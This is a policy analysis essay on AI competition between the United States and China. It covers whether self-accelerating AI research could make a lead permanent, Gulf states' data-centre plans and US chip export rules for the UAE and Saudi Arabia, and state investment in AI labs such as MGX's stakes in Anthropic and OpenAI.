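The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades. Treaties began to cap their arsenals in 1972, and the contest faded when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, mainly for political and economic reasons. By then several other countries had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan and North Korea tested theirs later. The comparison suggests that a lead of a few months in AI would matter very little, unless AI can improve its own design.

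### If AI speeds up its own development

The strongest argument that the race has a finish line is that AI research could speed itself up. Suppose the ability of AI systems doubles every four months and China is four months behind. Chinese systems then always have half the ability of American ones. Now suppose that American AI takes over most of the research and cuts the doubling time to one month. By the time China reaches the same stage four months later, American systems have doubled four times and are sixteen times as capable as Chinese ones. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, a lead of a few months becomes impossible to close.

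Fast growth alone is therefore not enough to support the argument. If growth is steadily exponential, the follower stays the same number of months behind, and if growth slows, the follower narrows the gap. Arbel and Tokson expect growth to slow, and point out that each further improvement in AI has so far required multiplying the amount of computing used. They think China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

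Self-acceleration would also weaken the usual ways of catching up, so a leader that may be easy to follow today could become very hard to follow later. A company whose AI was doing valuable research might keep that system to itself, which would prevent rivals from distilling it. They would have to steal it or do the work themselves. Automated research still needs chips for its experiments, so America's large advantage in compute would matter more than it does now.

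Measurements from mid-2026 do not support CFR's suggestion that the gap may already be widening because American firms use AI to develop their next models. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in June than V4 had been in April. Chinese laboratories also use AI to write code and design models, so any acceleration would not be limited to the United States.

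If American AI research did begin to accelerate faster than China could match, the number of months by which Chinese models lag should grow with each release, most clearly on tests that developers have not seen. Outsiders might notice this late, because CAISI and AISI can test only the models that companies let them use, and a laboratory that believed it was about to win would have good reason to hide its best one.

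## What do the Gulf states want, and what do they control?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to own data centres that run other people's models, and to gain income, influence and American protection from them. They are not trying to overtake American laboratories. They have land, energy and money but depend on Washington for chips, which the UAE gets on better terms than Saudi Arabia.

### What the two governments want

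Saudi Arabia and the UAE both need income that will outlast oil. In March 2026 the Saudi cabinet declared a "Year of AI", which Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* links to the goal of diversifying the economy. In October Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati company G42, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which leads the country's AI programme.

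A data centre lets an energy producer sell its power abroad as computing. But the UAE has no surplus electricity for AI. It used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used only about 3 terawatt-hours, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full load, one gigawatt of AI data centres would use almost three times as much electricity as all the existing ones, and the 5 gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi would add a quarter to national demand.

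The UAE's advantage is that it can build quickly, because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. An American developer can wait years for a grid connection. One $6.1 billion Emirati project, due in 2027, will supply a steady gigawatt of solar power. Panels produce nothing at night, so the project needs 5.2 gigawatts of them and a very large set of batteries. A new gas-fired plant will supply another gigawatt for data centres.

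The Gulf states also want closer American protection. If American companies depend on computers in Abu Dhabi, the United States has one more reason to defend the city. In May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, told an American audience that his country was "all in on American tech" and said, "We are not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told the business publication EnterpriseAM that the region is making itself "an integral part of America's global compute footprint".

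Both countries still have ties to China, however. The UAE promised to end its AI ties with China, but the Abu Dhabi funds Adia and Mubadala still invest there. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023. These links give both governments bargaining power, because American officials who measure victory by market share have to worry that a customer they refuse will turn to Huawei.

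The Emirati and Saudi governments both want AI that runs on their own soil and under their own laws. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in the Abu Dhabi project, says its first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Humain, the state-owned company leading the Saudi effort, and its American suppliers AMD and Cisco promise customers more control over where their data is stored and how their AI is governed, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). But data kept in the kingdom is also easier for the Saudi state to access than data held abroad.

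The UAE wants to supply AI to other countries as well as use it. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Omar Al Olama, the country's AI minister, expects a few models to dominate the world and wants to help governments that cannot build their own. He cites Emirati models such as Jais and K2 Think as exports. Al Otaiba says the Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half the world's population.

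Abu Dhabi has spread its effort across a university, a research laboratory and several companies. Saudi Arabia started later and is concentrating its effort in Humain, a company it launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Humain mainly sells computing capacity, though it is also developing an operating system and has helped launch a laptop. It competes with Abu Dhabi's G42 for the same chips and many of the same foreign customers. Each Gulf state is still building its own project, though Yasir Atalan of CSIS thinks they will have to treat their investments as "a shared regional project".

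### How G42 got its chips

G42 had to give up Huawei equipment before it could become a favoured American customer, because American officials feared that technology sold to G42 would end up in China. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, notes that G42 has divested from Huawei. The UAE as a whole has not broken with China, and its funds have Chinese investments.

During his Gulf visit in May 2025, Donald Trump joined the Emirati president in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt campus, which G42 was to build with American partners under a new agreement between the two governments, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other American technology in return for cutting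 its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, adds that the Emiratis promised to match their AI infrastructure spending at home with investment in the United States.

During the Riyadh part of the same trip, Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

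G42 and Humain could not import the chips without American licences, which took another six months. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS, the licensing agency, would monitor their compliance.

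This was a modest amount for countries whose plans are measured in gigawatts. Humain has since ordered about 6,000 similar chips that will draw 14 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need roughly 80 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the capacity the UAE plans for Abu Dhabi. The licences let Washington see how the two companies behaved before it sold them more. Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the first batch had reached the UAE.

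### The July 2026 rule

American export law sorts countries into groups, and a country's group determines which goods need a licence. Until July 2026 the UAE was in group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. D:4 was one of three groups for which BIS enforced its licence requirement for advanced chips.

The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register, moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, the group for close American allies. That move alone would have ended the chip licence requirement for the whole country, so BIS added an exception that keeps the requirement for the UAE but exempts buyers on an approved list.

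Emirati government agencies are on the list, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors are not. The American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI are also on it, along with their subsidiaries. These agencies and companies may all receive advanced chips without a licence. They can also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to buy other sensitive goods, such as certain military items and satellites. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may receive the chips without a licence but can't use that exception.

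The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 needs a licence to import chips for an unlisted company. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that the rule widened access to licence exceptions, which come with conditions. Some press reports had said incorrectly that it made controlled goods licence-free for the UAE.

G42 and Core42's privilege expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval to stay on the list. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves. Park told EnterpriseAM that they might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring. The condition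 is awkward for a government that wants sovereign AI, because its leading AI company can be sure of keeping the best terms only by becoming American.

BIS justified the rule by citing the two countries' military and commercial ties. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS mentioned Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

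Saudi Arabia still depends on an individual licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park warns that it "may be ephemeral" and suggests several reasons why the UAE's position is different. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2024, a status it shares only with India. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Timing may also have helped the UAE, which signed its AI agreement with Washington six months before Saudi Arabia did.

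Links with China explain less than they might seem to, since Congress has questioned both countries about them. Park has found no formal statement in which the United States prefers one country over the other because of these links.

The Emirati status is also less secure than it looks, because BIS issued the rule without prior notice or public comment and could withdraw it in the same way. Withdrawing the rule would still be harder than revoking a licence, because BIS would have to publish a new one. Abolishing the whole list would also take away a benefit from eight of the largest American technology companies, which would surely object. Humain has less of this protection.

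### Announced capacity and running capacity

The UAE-US AI Campus is planned to reach 5 gigawatts. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. People often confuse the two projects, which makes the cost hard to determine. Cabral reports a minister's figure of more than $30 billion for all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. At that price per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost about $150 billion.

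In May 2026 Al Otaiba expected the first 200 megawatts to come online "very soon". In June officials promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), though most other accounts gave 200. In late October The National reported that the 200 megawatts were not yet online and that it was unclear how far construction had progressed. The UAE's other data centres used 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 340 megawatts, for computing of every kind.

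Humain has raised its capacity targets faster than it has built. It aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, and it has raised its 2027 target to 1.7 gigawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). 100 megawatts are under construction at its planned campus in Oxagon, part of the new city of Neom. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take half of that, in phases from the last quarter of 2027.

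Humain's new agreement with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The first 14 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. The remaining 70, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, depend on final agreements, according to The National. In a separate deal, a Saudi state fund agreed to help finance Humain's chips for about 25 megawatts and power connections for up to a gigawatt, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

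Humain has systems in use. In August it said its AMD and Cisco equipment was running. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's Nvidia-based cloud already serves government and business customers. The announcements did not give either system's capacity in megawatts, so outsiders cannot compare the systems with the targets.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have so far announced far more data centre capacity than they have in operation. This does not prove that the plans will fail, since new data centres always start as announcements. Humain says it will sign up customers before it builds, then use their contracts to raise money. Its targets are therefore partly an offer to customers, and it could quietly lower them if too few sign up. The same is probably true of the later parts of the Abu Dhabi campus.

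### The strikes on data centres

In March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces and damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two were in the UAE and one was in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahrain site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military".

AWS said in September that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones.

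In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. In October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

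For years the Gulf states had presented themselves to investors as safe. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, called the war an "economic earthquake" for them. One of their motives for hosting American data centres was to commit the United States to defending the Gulf, but Iran cited an American military connection as its reason for hitting one of the centres.

The UAE has responded by revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters in September. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, underground buildings and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first gigawatt is to go ahead at the current site, with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that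 the project's details were under "continuous review".

Several smaller sites are harder to destroy than one large one, but they cost more because each needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. They are also worse for training large models, which works best when the chips are close together. A dispersed network would suit inference, because separate machines can process separate requests. If the UAE carries out the new plan, it may therefore find it easier to serve foreign customers than to train frontier models at home.

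A government also needs somewhere to move its work if its own data centre is hit. AWS can shift customers to data centres in other countries, but a state that runs its own systems usually cannot. Jesse Marks of Rihla Research & Advisory told EnterpriseAM that the Emiratis have taken a leading part in discussions of "digital embassies", servers that a state runs abroad under its own laws. Estonia already keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, whose officials cannot enter the facility without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet, and setting one up requires a host country willing to accept servers it may not inspect.

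Soliman thinks the war will not stop construction, and points out that Ukraine has kept expanding its computing under Russian attack. Building in the Gulf does continue, and the Middle East has about 2.2 gigawatts of data centres under construction, roughly double its current capacity. But Ukraine protected much of its government's data by moving it to foreign clouds in 2022, which is the opposite of what the Gulf states want to do. In Saudi Arabia, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's main airport in October 2026 and killed at least 13 people, and the kingdom postponed its largest investment conference to the following year.

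### Objections to the chip sales

American critics worry most that the chips will help China, through smuggling or rental. The UAE is a busy trading hub, and even the July rule states that smugglers might exploit the country's transport links.

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejects some of this commentary as inaccurate. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports his reply that the company has signed an assurance agreement and runs its American technology in a specially regulated environment. His company wants the chips, so his word alone is not enough, but the rules support part of his case. Every end user of a licence-free shipment must be on the approved list, and since November 2026 American restrictions on renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have applied to data centres anywhere in the world. An inspector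 can also count the machines in a large data centre more easily than trace loose chips through a chain of resellers.

The UAE would also lose much if American officials caught it helping China, because it needs new chips every year or two to stay useful to its customers. That makes deliberate diversion by G42 unlikely as long as the supply continues. The exemption for government agencies poses a greater risk, because the Emirati armed forces can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and an American officer is unlikely to have free access to their computer rooms.

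Critics also object that the sales will strengthen authoritarian governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies in which citizens cannot vote out their rulers and can go to prison for criticising them. AI could help these governments monitor messages, recognise faces and identify opponents. The July rule lets Emirati agencies buy, under certain conditions, some police and security equipment that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons. Those restrictions are partly meant to protect human rights.

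Supporters of the sales can reply that China would supply surveillance technology if the United States did not, and that American suppliers keep some influence over what their customers do. The first point is probably right, since Huawei already sells cloud services in Saudi Arabia. The second is doubtful. BIS said it would judge new Emirati applicants by American national security and foreign policy interests and by their record of compliance, but did not mention human rights. Washington could threaten to withhold chips over repression, but nothing in the rule suggests it intends to. Much police work also needs far less computing than a frontier model does, so chip controls would do little to prevent it. The objection is a reason for the United States not to equip Emirati security agencies itself, but refusing would not do much to protect Emirati dissidents.

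Democratic lawmakers have asked whether a deal with Trump's family influenced the chip approvals. An Abu Dhabi company, Aryam Investment 1, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million transaction. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the lawmakers said they would investigate if Democrats won Congress.

No public evidence shows that the purchase influenced the decision to allow the chip sales. Humain received permission for the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, and the published reasons for the July rule, including the defence partnership and the war with Iran, would justify some favour to the UAE. But the UAE later got much better terms than Saudi Arabia, and its defence ties do not rule out a further, private reason. The conflict of interest is harmful because outsiders cannot tell whether an official signed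 the rule on its merits or to please the president's family.

The deal is also risky for Abu Dhabi, because a later Congress or president could decide that the UAE bought its status improperly. Soliman doubts that American policy would reverse completely, since American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. He may be right about the companies' own data centres, but G42's exemption would be easier to drop, because it expires in April 2027 unless officials act.

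### Competitors, suppliers or brokers

The Gulf states compete with each other and with every other place that wants data centres, but they do not compete with the United States or China to build the best model. According to a Deloitte report cited by EnterpriseAM, their funds have invested in partnership with others rather than taking on the American and Chinese technology giants directly. The UAE uses generative AI more widely than the United States does, and adoption is one of the contests that people call the AI race.

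In the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, the UAE mainly supplies the American side with sites, electricity and money, and gets chips and a closer alliance in return. It gave up most of its freedom to broker between the two powers when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It could still become another kind of broker by selling American computing and its own models to countries in Africa and Asia that have neither. Al Otaiba and Al Olama describe this role, but the UAE's largest new data centres are not yet known to be running.

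Saudi Arabia also supplies the American side, but is less committed to it. It has kept Huawei's cloud and has a weaker claim on American chips. This gives it slightly more choice between the two powers, but less of what it needs from either. Humain's purchases from the American chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm do little to change this, because all three companies' advanced chips need American approval.

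The resources the Gulf states control are most valuable while American companies are short of electricity. If the United States speeds up its grid connections, those companies will have less reason to build in the Gulf, within range of Iranian missiles. Washington would find it hard to take back chips that are already in Abu Dhabi, but those chips lose value as better ones appear, and the American government can refuse to export each new generation.

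The April 2027 deadline will test how much bargaining power the UAE has. If BIS renews the exemption and lets G42 stay Emirati-owned, that will show that Washington needs Abu Dhabi too. If G42 has to accept an American parent to keep its chips, the UAE will own less of the industry it hoped would replace oil.

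## Why do states put public money into AI?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. No government spends nearly that much on AI, and the leading laboratories have had little trouble finding private investors. A state that adds public money therefore hopes to get something besides a financial return.

### Reasons to pay for what markets already fund

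One reason is that states can wait longer for returns than private funds, which usually have to pay their investors back within about ten years. Gulf News makes this argument about the Gulf's sovereign funds. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) quotes Xi Jinping telling Chinese financiers in July 2026 to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term". This patience is most useful for chip factories and basic research. It does not explain why a state would buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which investors who want faster returns are willing to fund.

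States also invest because private investors can't profit from every benefit their projects create. Taiwan earns more than 60 per cent of the world's revenue from making chips to other firms' designs, according to WTOP's *Uncle Sam Is Buying Stocks. Should Investors Follow?* (2026). A chip factory in Ohio would protect American customers' supply if a war closed Taiwan's factories, but its owner can't charge them for that protection. Private investors will therefore build too few such factories unless the government pays part of the cost.

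A government may also hope that owning part of a supplier will give it priority in a crisis or let it influence what the supplier makes. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, has a 26 billion yuan fund that invests in firms whose products the company wants. China Mobile then buys from these firms and develops technology with them. About 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, robots or quantum computing, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a trade column about three Chinese state funds.

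Governments also fear depending on a rival. After China restricted rare earth exports in April and October 2025, Washington invested more in mining companies. These companies accounted for nine of its first sixteen deals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. Leia Wang points out in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Beijing set up a national AI fund in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Each government's export controls gave the other a reason to spend, much as in a security dilemma.

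Race framing strengthens the fear of dependence more than it strengthens any other reason for public spending, because losing the race would make the dependence permanent. It also makes guaranteed access to chips and models seem more urgent. But it weakens the case for long-term investment, since a fifteen-year project is little use in a contest expected to end in three. It can also make sharing benefits look like a mistake, because knowledge that spreads to everyone reaches the rival too. A government that announces a race but spends on chip factories is preparing for a long competition.

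### The United States: private money and a few shares

American companies pay for most American AI. The federal government helps by funding research, opening federal land to data centres, speeding up permits for power stations and buying the companies' products, especially for the armed forces. For decades it supported industry through grants and tax breaks and generally avoided owning shares, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. The Trump administration began taking shares in companies in 2025, and Intel is its largest investment.

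In 2024 Joe Biden awarded Intel $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in loans to build factories in four states, according to PBS's *What economic and policy experts think about the U.S. government's stake*. Intel had not yet received much of the grant money by August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to pay it in exchange for shares. The government got about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. Most of this, $5.7 billion, came from grants that had been promised but not yet paid, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), and the rest came from a programme to make chips for the Pentagon.

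But the administration also removed the clawback terms from the $2.2 billion in grants already paid to Intel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. Those terms let the government recover its money if the company broke its promises. The shares do not replace that power. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) describes the stake as passive, with no board seat and no right to special information. The government's main remaining hold over Intel is that about a third of the shares are in escrow until the company makes progress on the Pentagon's chips. If the aim was to get factories built, the clawback terms may have been more useful than the shares.

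By autumn 2026 the administration had announced 43 such deals worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. They cover chips, minerals, energy and quantum computing, but none of the leading AI laboratories. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, complains of "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". US public money may also go to a company with a Gulf majority owner. The Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to award $300 million to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which is about 73 per cent owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to The National.

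### China: funds that invest in funds

A Chinese government guidance fund starts with money from a ministry, a local government or a state-owned company. Its managers usually pass the money to regional funds or private venture capital firms, which add other investors' money and pick the start-ups. Over two decades, guidance funds have gathered commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all kinds of industries. Leia Wang reports that nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

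China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, concentrates on the chip supply chain. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. It has backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several makers of chipmaking tools.

China's state banks also lend to the AI industry. Bank of China said in January 2025 that it would provide 1 trillion yuan of financial support to the industry over five years. Loans suit a data centre better than a young start-up, because the borrower must repay them whether or not the idea works. Local governments offer subsidies such as cheap computing time.

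Chinese state money is partly filling a gap in private funding that the state's own policies helped to create. State-affiliated investors supplied over 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, according to data cited by Chen. Their share was already nearly 79 per cent in 2021, but private investors had been more important earlier. Foreign investors' participation in Chinese venture capital fell from 54.8 per cent of deals by value in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. American restrictions drove some of them away, and Beijing drove away others when it fined and investigated its largest internet companies in 2021. Its 2018 rules on asset management had already cut off much domestic private funding.

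### From Abu Dhabi to San Francisco

Mubadala, which has $385 billion in assets, and G42 founded the AI fund MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*), so he oversees the country's largest investments in foreign AI.

MGX no longer invests only Abu Dhabi's money. In June 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with money from institutions in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. MGX will draw on the promised money over time and aims to spend about $10 billion a year. It now also owes a return to foreign pension funds, which may care little about Emirati strategy.

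MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February and OpenAI's $122 billion round in March, then joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. These amounts include every investor's contribution. "Co-led" may overstate MGX's role, because Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* names Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue as the leaders of the February round. MGX is also a partner in Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle launched in January 2025 with a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

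MGX has invested in three rival AI companies. Its investment chief told Bloomberg that OpenAI is strong with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access*. Backing all three is also a sensible hedge for an investor who believes AI is a race with one winner but can't tell which company it will be.

Anthropic's filings show how little control such a stake brings. On 26 October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to EnterpriseAM, it names no Gulf investor because none holds 5 per cent, the threshold for disclosure. Each ordinary Class A share has one vote, but a single share reserved for the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the voting power on most matters. An investor with just under 5 per cent of the Class A shares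 would therefore cast about 2.5 per cent of the votes on those matters. A trust run by five people with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Larger investors are in a similar position. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* calculates that Amazon will own about 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the listing, but its 1.92 billion Class N shares normally carry no votes.

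MGX's terms elsewhere are less clear. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares or published a similar account of its investors' rights. xAI has merged with SpaceX, so MGX presumably now holds a small stake in a much larger company that Elon Musk controls. MGX is one of the partners funding Stargate, but the public announcements do not mention any computing capacity reserved for it.

Owning shares in an AI company also does not guarantee access to its models. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company's Gulf shareholders lost access to its best models too. The investments may win goodwill instead. When the United States relaxed its chip controls on the UAE the following month, officials cited Emirati investment in America as one of their reasons.

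Qatar's motive seems closer to an ordinary investor's. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) bought into Anthropic in September 2025 because it saw the company as a leader in business AI and coding, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). QIA did not disclose the sum. Anthropic had at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), but changed its mind.

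Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has focused more on Humain, its own data-centre company, though Humain has also invested in xAI. MGX can profit if any laboratory it has invested in succeeds, wherever the computers are. Humain has to find customers for specific data centres, and if they don't come, it can't sell a half-empty one as easily as MGX can sell shares. In return for that risk, the Saudi state gets facilities on its own soil and can decide who uses them, within the limits of its American chip licences.

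### Pledges and payments

Most of the sums that governments and their funds announce are promises. Some cover many industries or many years, and the amounts spent are often secret.

| Investor or project | Promised or planned | Known spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion for 2026 | About $410 billion in 2025 | Tom's Hardware |
| US government equity deals, all sectors | About $30 billion since January 2025 | Up to $8.9 billion for Intel; the rest is unclear | Mint |
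| China's Big Fund, three rounds | 687 billion yuan (about $98 billion) | Unclear | Wang |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | About 5.4 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) | Sina |
| China's national venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Over 25 deals of unclear value | Wang |
| MGX's 2026 fund | $49 billion | Unclear; target of about $10 billion a year | NDTV |
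| QIA in the United States, all sectors | $500 billion over ten years | Unclear | Semafor |
| Stargate in the United States, all partners | Up to $500 billion by 2029 | Unclear | Gulf News |

A total of these rows would be misleading. Almost all the money in China's national AI fund came from the Big Fund's third round, so the total would count 60 billion yuan twice. Some Stargate spending may also appear in the accounts of the companies that supply it. QIA's promise is hard to take literally, because Maceda, in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*, puts the fund's total assets at around $557 billion. To keep the promise, QIA would have to sell most of its other assets, grow very quickly or count money from other investors.

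The four American companies planned to spend as much every five days as MGX hopes to invest in a year. Washington's stake in Intel would cover less than five days of their spending, and all three rounds of the Big Fund would cover about seven weeks. These comparisons overstate the gap, because the companies' $725 billion includes things other than AI and a yuan buys more construction in China than its dollar value suggests. Even so, state investment is too small to determine which country has the most computing power. It matters more in chip manufacturing, where private investors are hesitant, and in China, because many private investors have left the country.

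China's AI fund shows how slowly a pledge can become an investment. After 21 months, Sina could trace less than a tenth of the fund's money, spread over about 16 deals. In one of them, the fund bought 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek for about 980 million yuan. The fund has never published a list of its investments, so it may have spent more. In October 2026 an official at the industry ministry said only that the fund had backed a number of good projects.

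### Profits and idle chips

Some of these investments have made large paper gains. The US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth $61 billion at their peak and later fell to about $41 billion. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) estimates that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The state-run China Internet Investment Fund has invested in 100 companies, 36 of which have listed their shares, though only about a third of its investments are in AI.

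A rising share price is weak evidence that public investment has worked. The United States bought a stake in Intel so that advanced chips would be made at home, but Intel's shares could rise fivefold without the company opening a new factory. A profit also doesn't show that the state's money was needed. Abu Dhabi gained from MGX's stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic had more than 300 other investors and would probably have raised the money anyway.

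The American government also has no good way to judge its own results. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as a one-off cost, and no agency keeps a full list of what the government owns. When Washington bought into banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general to oversee the programme. No equivalent office oversees the current investments. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to ethics filings reported by Fortune. The White House says a trust managed by his children holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading, but the purchases create an apparent conflict of interest because he sets chip policy.

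Waste is easier to find in China. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. Guidance funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years, but Leia Wang finds that they usually act on much shorter horizons because they delegate to regional and private managers. Many investors now hope to sell overpriced companies before the money runs out. Wang argues that this waste is partly how Chinese industrial policy works. Beijing also financed large numbers of solar and electric car companies. Many of them failed, but China came to lead both industries.

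The solar precedent is encouraging for Beijing but imperfect. A bankrupt solar company leaves behind a factory that a competitor can use for years, whereas AI chips lose much of their value as better ones appear. Some chips sit idle in small local data centres, which is especially wasteful for China because export controls make chips much harder to replace than money. Chen raises the wider concern that state money will build more capacity than the economy can use.

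### Do investors get a say over safety?

State investors have so far gained very little say over how laboratories handle dangerous models. The published accounts of the Gulf deals mention no safety conditions, and Anthropic's voting rules would let its founders and its trust ignore a Gulf shareholder who asked for more caution or less. In China, the national AI fund owns 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, which gives it hardly any power as a shareholder. Liang Wenfeng led DeepSeek's funding round in June 2026 and kept control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

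A laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars a year has reason to listen to potential investors. But their influence before a funding round could just as easily lead it to release models sooner.

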